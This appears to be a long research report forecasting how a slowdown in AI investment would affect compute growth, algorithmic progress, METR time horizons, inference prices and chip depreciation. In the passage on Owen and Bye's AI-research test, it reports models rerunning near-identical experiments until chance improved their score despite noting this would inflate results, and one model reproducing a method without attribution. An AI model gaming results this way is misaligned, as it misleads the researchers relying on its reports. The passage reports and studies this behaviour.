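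Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the best evidence that developing better methods doesn't take much computing power. He listed 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and added up the operations in the experiments that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more computing power than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A quarter needed almost none. The inventors of the transformer trained all their models on a single machine with eight older chips. So people can discover a method with little computing power even if it is useful only at large scale.

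However, Barnett could count only published experiments, so his totals leave out failures and many of the later full-scale tests. Among innovations that needed substantial computing power, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. Even with chips improving 1.3-fold a year, the price of such an innovation nearly doubles annually, so a flat research budget would pay for about half as many each year as the year before. The real loss would probably be smaller, because researchers who are short of chips run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

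Chinese developers already work under something like these conditions. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on faster chips for a version of Llama that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. Even if it is accurate, a developer that follows others can learn from their models and published mistakes, and there would be fewer of these to learn from if every developer were short of chips.

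### Better data

The other solution to Ho's puzzle is that most of the gain comes from data. Developers once trained models on raw web pages. They now filter those pages heavily, add text written by other models, and pay specialists for examples. Beren Millidge made this case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), while noting that new algorithms had recently begun to contribute more. One of his examples is reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets a reward for success. It began to work partly because earlier progress had made models good enough to succeed sometimes.

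Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Newer data raised efficiency 12-fold over the period, and newer recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Changing both together raised it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent, but independent gains would have multiplied to 44-fold.

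Data improvements seem to depend less on scale than the transformer does, which would help them survive a bust. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. They also point out that most of the datasets they used are selections from the same collection of web pages, and that more careful selection can add only so much. Their largest runs were tiny by commercial standards, so they may have missed gains in model design that appear only at scale.

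### What a year of flat spending would be worth

The effect of flat spending depends heavily on who is right in this dispute. Computing power now grows fivefold a year. If methods also improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. With flat spending, computing power would grow 1.3-fold a year, and if methods kept improving threefold regardless, effective compute would grow 3.9-fold. That is half the current pace on a logarithmic scale, so a year of flat spending would produce roughly the progress now made in six months. The table repeats the calculation for methods that depend partly or wholly on growth in computing power.

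| Share of the gain from methods that depends on growing computing power | Months of progress per year if methods now improve 3-fold | If methods now improve 10-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8 |
| Half | 4 | 5 |
| All | 2 | 2 |

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ widely, but the rate matters less here than how much that progress depends on computing power. The first row is implausible because so many of the largest gains have come from scale, and the last is implausible because people have found so many useful methods on small machines. Something near the middle row seems most reasonable, though the experiments behind it are small.

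Most of this evidence also concerns pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, including letting a model use more computing power to work through each answer. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much those techniques depend on scale. Epoch AI notes that capabilities had recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. That is some evidence for the upper rows.

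### Why prices could keep falling

Everything so far concerns the technical frontier, but the unit cost of AI is also falling very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

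These are prices for test questions, and the cost of finished work may fall more slowly because somebody still has to check it. The prices can also be below the cost of production if investors cover the losses, which they might stop doing in a bust. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. For open models alone, where competition keeps prices close to cost, the decline was about threefold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

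Costs could keep falling while progress at the frontier slows, as they did for solar panels during the 15 years when the laboratory record stood still. Engineers can make existing models run faster, and newer chips can run them more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Its index also accounts for memory and the links between chips. The savings from newer chips would shrink if companies stopped buying them.

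Another source is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 40% fewer parameters (the internal numbers a model learns) and took 3% as much computing power to train. The saving is partly an accounting effect. If the large model cost $100 million to train and the small one $3 million, the small one looks 33 times more efficient, but nobody could have made it without first spending the $100 million.

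*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* describes how this works for recent models, with a smaller model learning from the step-by-step reasoning that a leading model writes out. Distillation gives cheaper models abilities that already exist, but it doesn't make the best models more capable.

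After a bust, developers could keep distilling the leading models that already existed, but the gains from doing so would gradually run out. The best open models that fit on a consumer's graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. If the frontier stopped advancing and that pattern held, small models would catch up within about a year. Developers would then have no better models to distill, though they could still make small models smaller and cheaper.

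In Roodman and Bye's figures, the cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when the level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The 13-fold average therefore depends on a steady supply of new levels. If frontier models stopped reaching them, the figures suggest the average would drop below fivefold within about two years. Some of the early drop happens because companies lose the high prices they could charge before they had competitors, so the underlying technical slowdown may be milder. Even 4.7-fold a year is far faster than the price of solar panels has ever fallen.

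### AI as a substitute for computing power

If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, developers might make up for slower growth in computing power by doing much more research. Economists use a number, *r*, to describe how much the extra research would help. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2ʳ. On a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the AI systems improve AI faster than the improvements get harder to find, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

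Epoch AI reports that some estimates of *r* are above 1 and others are below it. Many of them assume that methods improve threefold a year, and a higher rate would raise *r*. But they also attribute to research effort some gains that may have come from training larger models. If so, *r* would be lower, perhaps by a lot. Ho thinks the shortage of computing power would probably prevent runaway progress, but doesn't rule it out. Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind the whole debate are weaker than most people realize, and that experiments would do more to settle it than further theory.

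Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI can invent a training method on its own. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, and asked them for a technique that would beat a strong existing one. They then compared the results with a method from a human-written paper that neither model had seen.

After a correction for its technique's slow training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, despite writing in their notes that this would inflate the result. Human researchers had to check everything, which offset some of the labor the models were meant to save.

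Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly recreating that method without attribution. Even these models did not fully match the original, so they still have difficulty carrying out research ideas as well as coming up with them. This was only one task, though, and a model that fails to match one good paper may still be useful in a team with people.

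*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar verdict from two case studies, but notes that agents do make progress when success is easy to verify. A good deal of real work is of this kind, and AI can already write research software, build datasets and adjust a program to improve a known score. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the research work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how much of it current AI automates. Tasks with high ratings could speed up long before those with low ones. Choosing training data may be one of the first to speed up, since an agent can try many selections and keep whichever gives the best model.

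These results go out of date quickly. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for the testing organization METR that public models were getting better at skills relevant to AI research and that these skills were becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The same month, Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

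Better AI researchers, human or not, would still need chips to test their ideas. OpenRSI, a project building realistic tests of AI-run research, lists sample tasks that take 5,815 to 20,864 H100-hours per attempt. At $2.50 an hour, one attempt costs roughly $15,000 to $52,000. A good researcher can save some of that by choosing experiments well and stopping the hopeless ones early. But an AI system that does research also runs on chips. A developer with a fixed supply of chips would have to divide them among the AI that proposes experiments, the experiments themselves and the customers who pay for both.

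## Forecasts of AI capability with slower growth in computing power

Effective compute measures the inputs to a model rather than its capability. To forecast capability after a spending cut, researchers need a measure of performance that they can relate to computing power. They usually use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate.

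*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives a simple rule that if R&D compute, the computing power developers use for training and experiments, grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. The rule is a good starting point, but it probably overstates the effect of a slowdown because it assumes that neither people nor AI systems can make up for missing chips.

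### How METR measures time horizons

METR gives each AI agent more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a human expert needs for a task. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.

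That figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long GPT-5 works on them. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human times come mostly from skilled contractors who are new to the project, so an experienced employee might need less time. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work.

Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. When METR (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks, the doubling time for the whole period was still 196 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. If the horizon doubles every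 seven months, an error of that size shifts forecast dates by about eight months.

Growth has been faster recently. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A forum post on METR's January 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

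### From computing power to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues start with two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

*dA/dt* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*Y* is the 50% time horizon, *C* is the computing power used for training, and *A* is the efficiency of the methods, so *AC* is effective compute. *F* is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. *E* is the computing power used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

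The derivation uses logarithmic growth rates, which add together when quantities multiply. If γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, the first equation gives

growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that methods improve at a rate proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. As methods get better, *A*^β rises and slows further progress. Progress can stay steady only if *E*^λ rises just as fast, which requires

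growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*

A developer whose experimental computing power stops growing finds improvements more and more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues say the adjustment takes only months if computing power keeps growing at its recent rate.

They then assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, so that *C* and *E* both grow at the same rate *g*. Putting the pieces together gives the rule:

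growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

The horizon and R&D compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so under these equations γ must have been constant. If γ stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to growth in R&D compute.

The example in the table uses two values from the paper, γ = 0.454 and λ/β = 0.95. "Half the growth rate" here means computing power doubles once a year instead of twice.

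| Yearly growth | Computing power grows fourfold | Computing power grows twofold |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of methods | 3.7-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Effective compute | 15-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Time horizon | 3.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Doubling time of the horizon | about 7 months | about 14 months |

A small change in the doubling time makes a large difference over several years. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon grows about 35-fold in three years. At half that growth rate, it grows about sixfold.

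### The evidence for the rule

Developers often release one model in several sizes, trained with the same methods but different amounts of computing power. *A* is then the same for every size, so the horizon should rise in a straight line with training compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the open model families Llama 3.1, from Meta, and Qwen 2.5, from Alibaba. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They had direct measurements for Llama from METR's tasks, but these were less careful than usual.

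The 30 data points covered a roughly 10,000-fold range of computing power. A fit with the same slope for every family and benchmark, but a separate starting level for each combination, explained 90.6% of the variation. The line flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta had trained all three sizes of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with too little data. Counting only the computing power that a well-balanced model would have needed for the same result raised the share explained to 94.9%.

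This is decent evidence that γ is roughly constant, though it comes from only two families. It doesn't test the second equation, because methods don't change within a family. The claim that better methods depend only on experimental computing power remains an assumption.

Past data can't be used to settle that either, because computing power, research staff and the time horizon all grew roughly exponentially. The horizon would have looked proportional to either of the other two. Economists had the same trouble distinguishing Wright's law from a time-based trend, and needed data from wartime production to do it. AI has not yet had a long slowdown in the growth of computing power that would provide a similar test.

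### Why distant milestones slip the most

The paper's main forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing power up to 2030. On those figures, computing power grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. The forecast assumes that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030. It projects that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend, and with 80% reliability seven years later than on the old trend.

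OpenAI expected its spending to keep rising, but too slowly to keep computing power growing at its old rate. Under the rule, such a slowdown causes long delays in AI capability even without a bust and even if the company is successful.

Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen at the slower pace. Suppose the growth rate halves after two more doublings, so that each doubling takes 14 months instead of seven. A milestone six doublings away then has four left, which take 56 months instead of 28, so it arrives 28 months late. A milestone ten doublings away has eight left and arrives 56 months late. An agent's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach the same task length and is delayed longer.

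### How 2026 models compare with the forecast

The projected slowdown starts in about 2028, so the paper's forecasts for 2026 are close to the old trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) started from Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of five hours and calculated that the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. But Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, an increase that should have taken almost nine months at a seven-month doubling time.

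The measurement is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few tasks that long, and for many of those it has only estimated how long humans take. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's horizons for later models are therefore a poor guide to exactly how far those models are ahead of the old trend.

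In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the chart greatly overstates what AI can do at work. One extrapolation from benchmark scores put the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. OpenAI's figures for its own research work imply a horizon of about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's imply about 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations predicted.

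A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, which would take four years at the old pace and eight years at half that pace. So if Naam is right about the length of the horizon, a slowdown in computing power would delay useful real-world work by more than METR's chart suggests. Naam's figures do not show whether the rule is wrong, since two horizons can differ greatly in length and still respond to computing power the same way.

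### The three spending scenarios

The scenarios in the section on AI finance covered only 2027, so applying the rule over three years requires assumptions about 2028 and 2029. This section assumes that spending keeps changing at the same rate in those years, except that after a halving it stays at its new level. It also assumes that purchases of computing equipment rise and fall with capex, that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year, that owners scrap no chips, and that R&D keeps the same share of the total.

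The first row below shows the recent trend, in which purchases double and total computing capacity grows 2.6-fold each year. The last two columns show growth in the 50% horizon, assuming that before the slowdown it was doubling every seven months or growing tenfold a year.

| Spending from 2027 to 2029 | Computing power at the end of 2029 (end of 2026 = 1) | Horizon growth, seven-month trend | Horizon growth, tenfold-a-year trend |
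|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 17.6 | 35-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Rises 37% a year, the October 2026 expectation for 2027 | 7.5 | 12-fold | 130-fold |
| Rises 15% a year | 5.4 | 8-fold | 57-fold |
| Stays flat | 4.2 | 6-fold | 32-fold |
| Halves in 2027, then stays flat | 2.6 | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |

If AI's time horizon starts at 16 hours, the longest METR could measure reliably, and keeps doubling every seven months, then by the end of 2029 AI could complete tasks that take people about 14 working weeks. With flat spending, the horizon would be a little over two working weeks, and if spending halved, it would be just over one. Capability would still rise in every scenario, even though halving spending would be a severe bust in any industry.

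Even the 37% rise expected in October would slow AI down, according to the rule, because the old pace required a doubling.

The results are fairly sensitive to the assumptions. If owners scrapped a fifth of their chips each year, the horizon would grow 4.8-fold with flat spending and 2.4-fold if spending halved. The table compares future growth with the 2.6-fold growth of total capacity, but the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. If the comparison used fivefold growth instead, flat spending would lengthen the horizon only about threefold.

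The table is too pessimistic because the rule assumes that all progress in methods depends on growth in computing power. The evidence on algorithmic progress in the previous section suggested that about half of it does. If the other half continued regardless, then on the seven-month trend the horizon would grow about ninefold in three years with flat spending and about sixfold if spending halved.

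The tenfold-a-year column is more doubtful, because the recent speed-up may have had causes other than growth in computing power. *METR Time Horizons* projected that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A developer that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training compute increases the compute used for reinforcement learning 50-fold without buying more chips, but it can't repeat that increase. If this was an important cause of the speed-up, growth would have slowed even without a cut in spending.

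### Research labor and AI that improves AI

Whitfill and colleagues added research staff in an extension of their model, replacing *E* in the second equation with a mixture of experimental computing power and labor *L*:

*dA/dt* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × (*E*^(1−α) × *L*^α)^λ

With α set at about 0.67 for OpenAI, labor counts for twice as much as computing power in finding better methods. Halving the growth of computing power still slows horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. Labor offsets little of the slowdown because it affects only methods, while computing power also goes directly into training, and because OpenAI's staff had been growing just 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its computing power. If a bust slowed hiring as well, the slowdown would return to 50%.

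The extension covers human staff, but if AI systems do the research, effective labor could grow far faster than any company can hire. Suppose it grew tenfold a year while computing power grew fourfold. By the same formula, halving the growth of computing power would slow the horizon's growth by only about 28%, if labor kept growing at that rate.

METR has found signs that AI is already speeding up research. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is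 Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The increase was also only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

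If AI labor did double the pace, the main version of the model is wrong for Anthropic, because it leaves no role for labor. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that the speed-up rules out the strongest claims that computing power is a bottleneck. Davidson still thinks that a bottleneck could appear later and that many new methods may work only at larger scales. Progress could then depend on bigger training runs even with unlimited AI researchers.

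Whitfill and colleagues say their rule applies only until a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own methods so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. Some people think this is close. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

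A spending cut before that point would have two opposing effects. AI systems that do research would make each chip more productive, which would partly offset the cut, but a developer with fewer new chips could also run fewer of these systems. The second effect could be large, because losing AI labor would slow the improvement of the models that supply it. The effect of a bust depends heavily on its timing. A cut in 2027 might delay the automation of research, but a few years later developers might depend much less on new chips.

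### If the relationship bends

The model could also fail if each further increase in computing power improves capability less than the last. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by letting γ fall as computing power rises, which fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better. The forecast delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% reliability then grew from two years to seven. If γ rises instead, their main forecast overstates the delays.

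Part of the apparent trend may also come from the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

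A model entering the easy range could rise through it with little real improvement, so the past doubling time might overstate how much capability each increase in computing power produced. The best models are now well past that range, and Fithian found a nearly even relationship beyond it, so the easy range is not in itself a reason to expect growth to slow. But Fithian's data can't show what happens for tasks lasting weeks or months.

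### Forecasts that depend on the amount of computing power

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, steady progress needs growing computing power. Other models let a fixed stock of chips keep producing progress. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses one to study how long the United States and China could sustain an agreement to pause AI development. Its central equation is

pace of progress = research productivity × √(research compute)

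Quadrupling computing power doubles the pace, and halving computing power reduces the pace by 29%. Research productivity also rises with capability, because better models help with research. It rises tenfold over the course of Gan's scenario, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Gan's scenario takes 18 months if computing power doubles every six months. With everything else unchanged, it would take about 22 months if computing power doubled once a year, and about 32 months if it stopped growing. In the other model, halving the growth rate doubles the time needed, and progress fades if growth stops.

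Much of the gap arises because Gan starts with AI that can already do much of the research, a case Whitfill and colleagues exclude. Gan describes the numbers as an illustration, and neither the square root nor the tenfold rise in productivity is estimated from data. Still, the comparison shows that an assumption about AI research that nobody has yet tested well can change the forecast delay from many years to a few months.

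Forum projections start from what AI companies could afford if investors stopped covering their losses. One answer to *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains* assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic each reach about $100 billion in yearly revenue with models not much better than those available when it was posted. A gigawatt of AI computing costs $10 to $15 billion a year to use, so each company could pay for about 5 gigawatts in total. Meta and Google could also stay at this level, according to the answer.

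But to stay on the old trend, each company would need a single 5-gigawatt training system in 2028, in addition to the chips that serve customers. A company that had 5 gigawatts in total and used half for training would have a system half that size. Because training compute on the old trend grows fivefold a year, the company would at first be only about five months behind. The delay would lengthen for as long as revenue failed to keep up.

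Another forum projection puts the computing power behind 2031 models at 200 to 400 times that of the models in use at the time of the projection. A bursting bubble might cut this by up to a factor of three, a delay of about eight months if computing power grows fivefold a year. The projection assumes that at least one company could still afford 2 to 4 gigawatts for training by 2030, which would require yearly revenue of perhaps $40 to $80 billion. OpenAI's revenue was already running at $50 billion a year in November 2026, so this assumption no longer looks very optimistic.

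These delays are much shorter than Whitfill and colleagues' because the comparisons stop in 2028 and 2031. An eight-month delay in 2031 is modest if computing power then resumes its old growth, but it would become much longer if growth stayed low.

### Would a crash slow AI for long?

Benjamin Todd expects powerful AI to arrive later if AI shares crash. People who replied to him disagreed mainly about how much later. One reader argued that a crash would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. A crash could stop investment from multiplying every year, which growth in computing power depends on, and could stop more people from joining the field, which progress in algorithms partly depends on.

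The reader contrasted AI with the iPhone. In 2017 Apple held more than $250 billion in cash and had no good way to invest it, so losing outside funding would hardly have slowed it. AI developers are in nearly the opposite position, since they can use almost all the computing power they can pay for.

Todd agreed that AI would slow a lot if investment fell far and stayed down, but doubted that a crash in share prices would necessarily have that effect. Equipment already on order would keep arriving after investment was cut, so new models built with it might revive investors' interest before the slowdown had fully set in.

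That last point persuaded the reader to stop worrying that lower investment and weaker models would keep reinforcing each other. If models keep improving for two years after a crash, investors have little reason to conclude that the technology has failed. Whitfill and colleagues ignore such delays in their equations, where new computing power improves models at once. The first-year losses in the scenarios are therefore probably too large, and some would come later.

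Delays help much less if investors are already disappointed for other reasons, such as revenue, interest rates or local opposition to data centers, because better models would not necessarily change their minds. Equipment also can't arrive on time if the company building the data center has lost its financing.

The length of a cut may therefore matter more than its depth. If spending halved in 2027, returned to its 2026 level in 2028 and rose by 37% in 2029, computing power at the end of 2029 would be 4.3 times its starting level, slightly more than if spending had stayed flat. Under the seven-month trend, the time horizon would grow about sixfold in both cases.

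## What would remain after an AI bust, and who would own it

The forecasts above mostly assumed that owners never scrap a chip. That assumption makes little difference over a year or two, but in a long bust, how long the chips lasted would largely determine how much computing power remained. It would also affect how much creditors recovered from a failed company, since chips are the most expensive thing the industry buys.

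According to Van Nieuwerburgh, computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and the building and its power supply make up the rest. The table gives the exact split for the $8.2 billion campus described earlier. It also lists three assets that are not in any construction budget, including model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Asset | Share of campus cost | What a long bust does to it |
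|---|---|---|
| Chips and networking | 68% | They fail or go out of date within years |
| Building and cooling | 27% | It lasts about 20 years but may need refitting |
| Power connection | 5% | It lasts for decades if someone needs the power |
| Model weights | – | They never wear out, but better models overtake them |
| Published methods | – | Anyone can still use them |
| Trained people | – | They change employers or leave the field |

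### How long AI chips last

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it. Most large buyers assume five or six years, while the neocloud Nebius assumes four. Early in 2025, Amazon went back from six years to five for some of its servers and networking equipment, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

Critics think even five years is too long. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues in Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* that AI chips stay useful for only one to three years, because they wear out and newer chips overtake them. Investor Michael Burry, who has bet against Nvidia's shares, says long depreciation schedules will understate big technology companies' costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026).

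The one-gigawatt campus in the section on AI finance would have to earn $8.6 billion a year above its running costs if its hardware lasted six years, and $13.3 billion a year if it lasted three.

The evidence that chips wear out in three years is weak. Critics often cite a failure rate of 9% a year, which *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) traces to Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model. The investor Tunguz turns this into 27% over three years, but with compounding it is 25%, and 57% of the chips would still work after six years. Actual survival would probably be higher, because Meta was counting faults that interrupted a training run of about two months, and such faults do not always destroy the chip.

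Tunguz also cites a claim that heavily used chips last three years at most, but that limit is hard to believe. Nvidia launched its A100 chip in 2020. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that in September 2026 cloud companies had rented out 90% of the A100s they were offering, up from 74% in March. Not all of these chips are six years old, because Nvidia kept selling A100s for some years.

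AI chips can become worthless while they still work. DSHR's Blog (2025) compares them to Bitcoin-mining machines, which become obsolete when their earnings no longer cover their electricity. An H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024, can draw 700 watts, and a data center needs roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run one H100 costs about 11 cents an hour. H100s rented for about $3.11 an hour in November 2026, so rents could fall by 96% before they no longer covered electricity. Owners also pay for staff, repairs and space, so they would shut the chips off before rents fell that far.

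When power is scarce, owners can have reason to retire working chips earlier. According to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour in September 2026, and a B200, a newer chip that draws about 1,000 watts, rented for $6.75. The B200 earned 44% more per kilowatt, so an owner who can't get more electricity has a reason to replace working H100s. That reason would weaken in a bust, when fewer companies would be competing for power, so old chips might well run for longer.

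H100 rents have swung widely. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) cites an index that fell by about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. Another index rose by nearly 60% in the year to November 2026. If the two indexes are comparable, rents were then about 30% lower than three years earlier. Even current prices are uncertain. In mid-October, one measure based on transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (*H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, EconoTimes, 2026).

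The rise in rents is encouraging for anyone who owns old chips, but it happened during a shortage. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than supply. Rents had slumped when chips were easier to get, and they could slump again. Tight credit may also explain part of the increase. The financial website ZeroHedge suggests that lenders now lend less against chips, so companies that would have bought them have to rent.

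SiliconANGLE (2025) defends the six-year schedule by arguing that owners can move a chip to easier work as it ages. The chip would train leading models for two years, answer customers' queries for two more, and then run less urgent jobs for the final two. This is a sensible way to keep a chip busy, but the later jobs probably pay less.

Ornn, which sells data on chip rents, argues that chips last a long time, and points out that a five-year A100 contract costs 80% as much per hour as a one-month contract. For the newer B200, Ornn's figure is only 54%, and a three-year contract costs 69% as much as a one-month contract. Together these prices imply that a B200 would earn about 31% of its initial rent in its fourth and fifth years. Its owner would collect 77% of five years' rent in the first three years, but a six-year depreciation schedule would charge only half of the chip's cost to those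 years. The prices are analysts' estimates, not binding offers. If they are roughly right, six years is a plausible working life for a new chip, but much too long an estimate of how long it keeps its value.

### How deep a cut would stop growth

We can now use the stock and flow rule to calculate how far chip purchases would have to fall for installed AI computing to stop growing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so chips added that year made up two-thirds of the year-end stock. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If purchases in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, they will make up 62.5% of the stock at the end of 2026.

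To keep the stock level in 2027, companies need only replace what they scrap. If they scrap a sixth of a stock of 100 units, they need to buy 16.7 units. That is 27% of the 62.5 units they bought in 2026, so purchases could fall by 73%. The last column assumes that chips improve 1.3-fold per dollar, as they have been.

| Average chip life | Share scrapped each year | Cut that stops growth, same computing per dollar | Cut that stops growth, chips 1.3 times better |
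|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 17% | 73% | 79% |
| 5 years | 20% | 68% | 75% |
| 4 years | 25% | 60% | 69% |
| 3 years | 33% | 47% | 59% |
| 2 years | 50% | 20% | 38% |

These are cuts in equipment purchases, and companies might finish their buildings first. Equipment is two-thirds of the cost, so a company that cut nothing else would reach the first row's 73% cut in equipment purchases by reducing its total spending by 49%.

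The table also assumes that owners scrap the same share of chips every year, but the stock is very young. Of every 100 units at the end of 2026, about 63 would date from 2026, 25 from 2025, 9 from 2024 and 3 from earlier years. If every chip lasted exactly three years, owners would have few to replace in 2027, and purchases could fall by 85% before the stock shrank. In 2029, they would have to replace everything they bought in 2026, and the stock would stop growing if purchases were 54% below the 2026 level, even with better chips each year.

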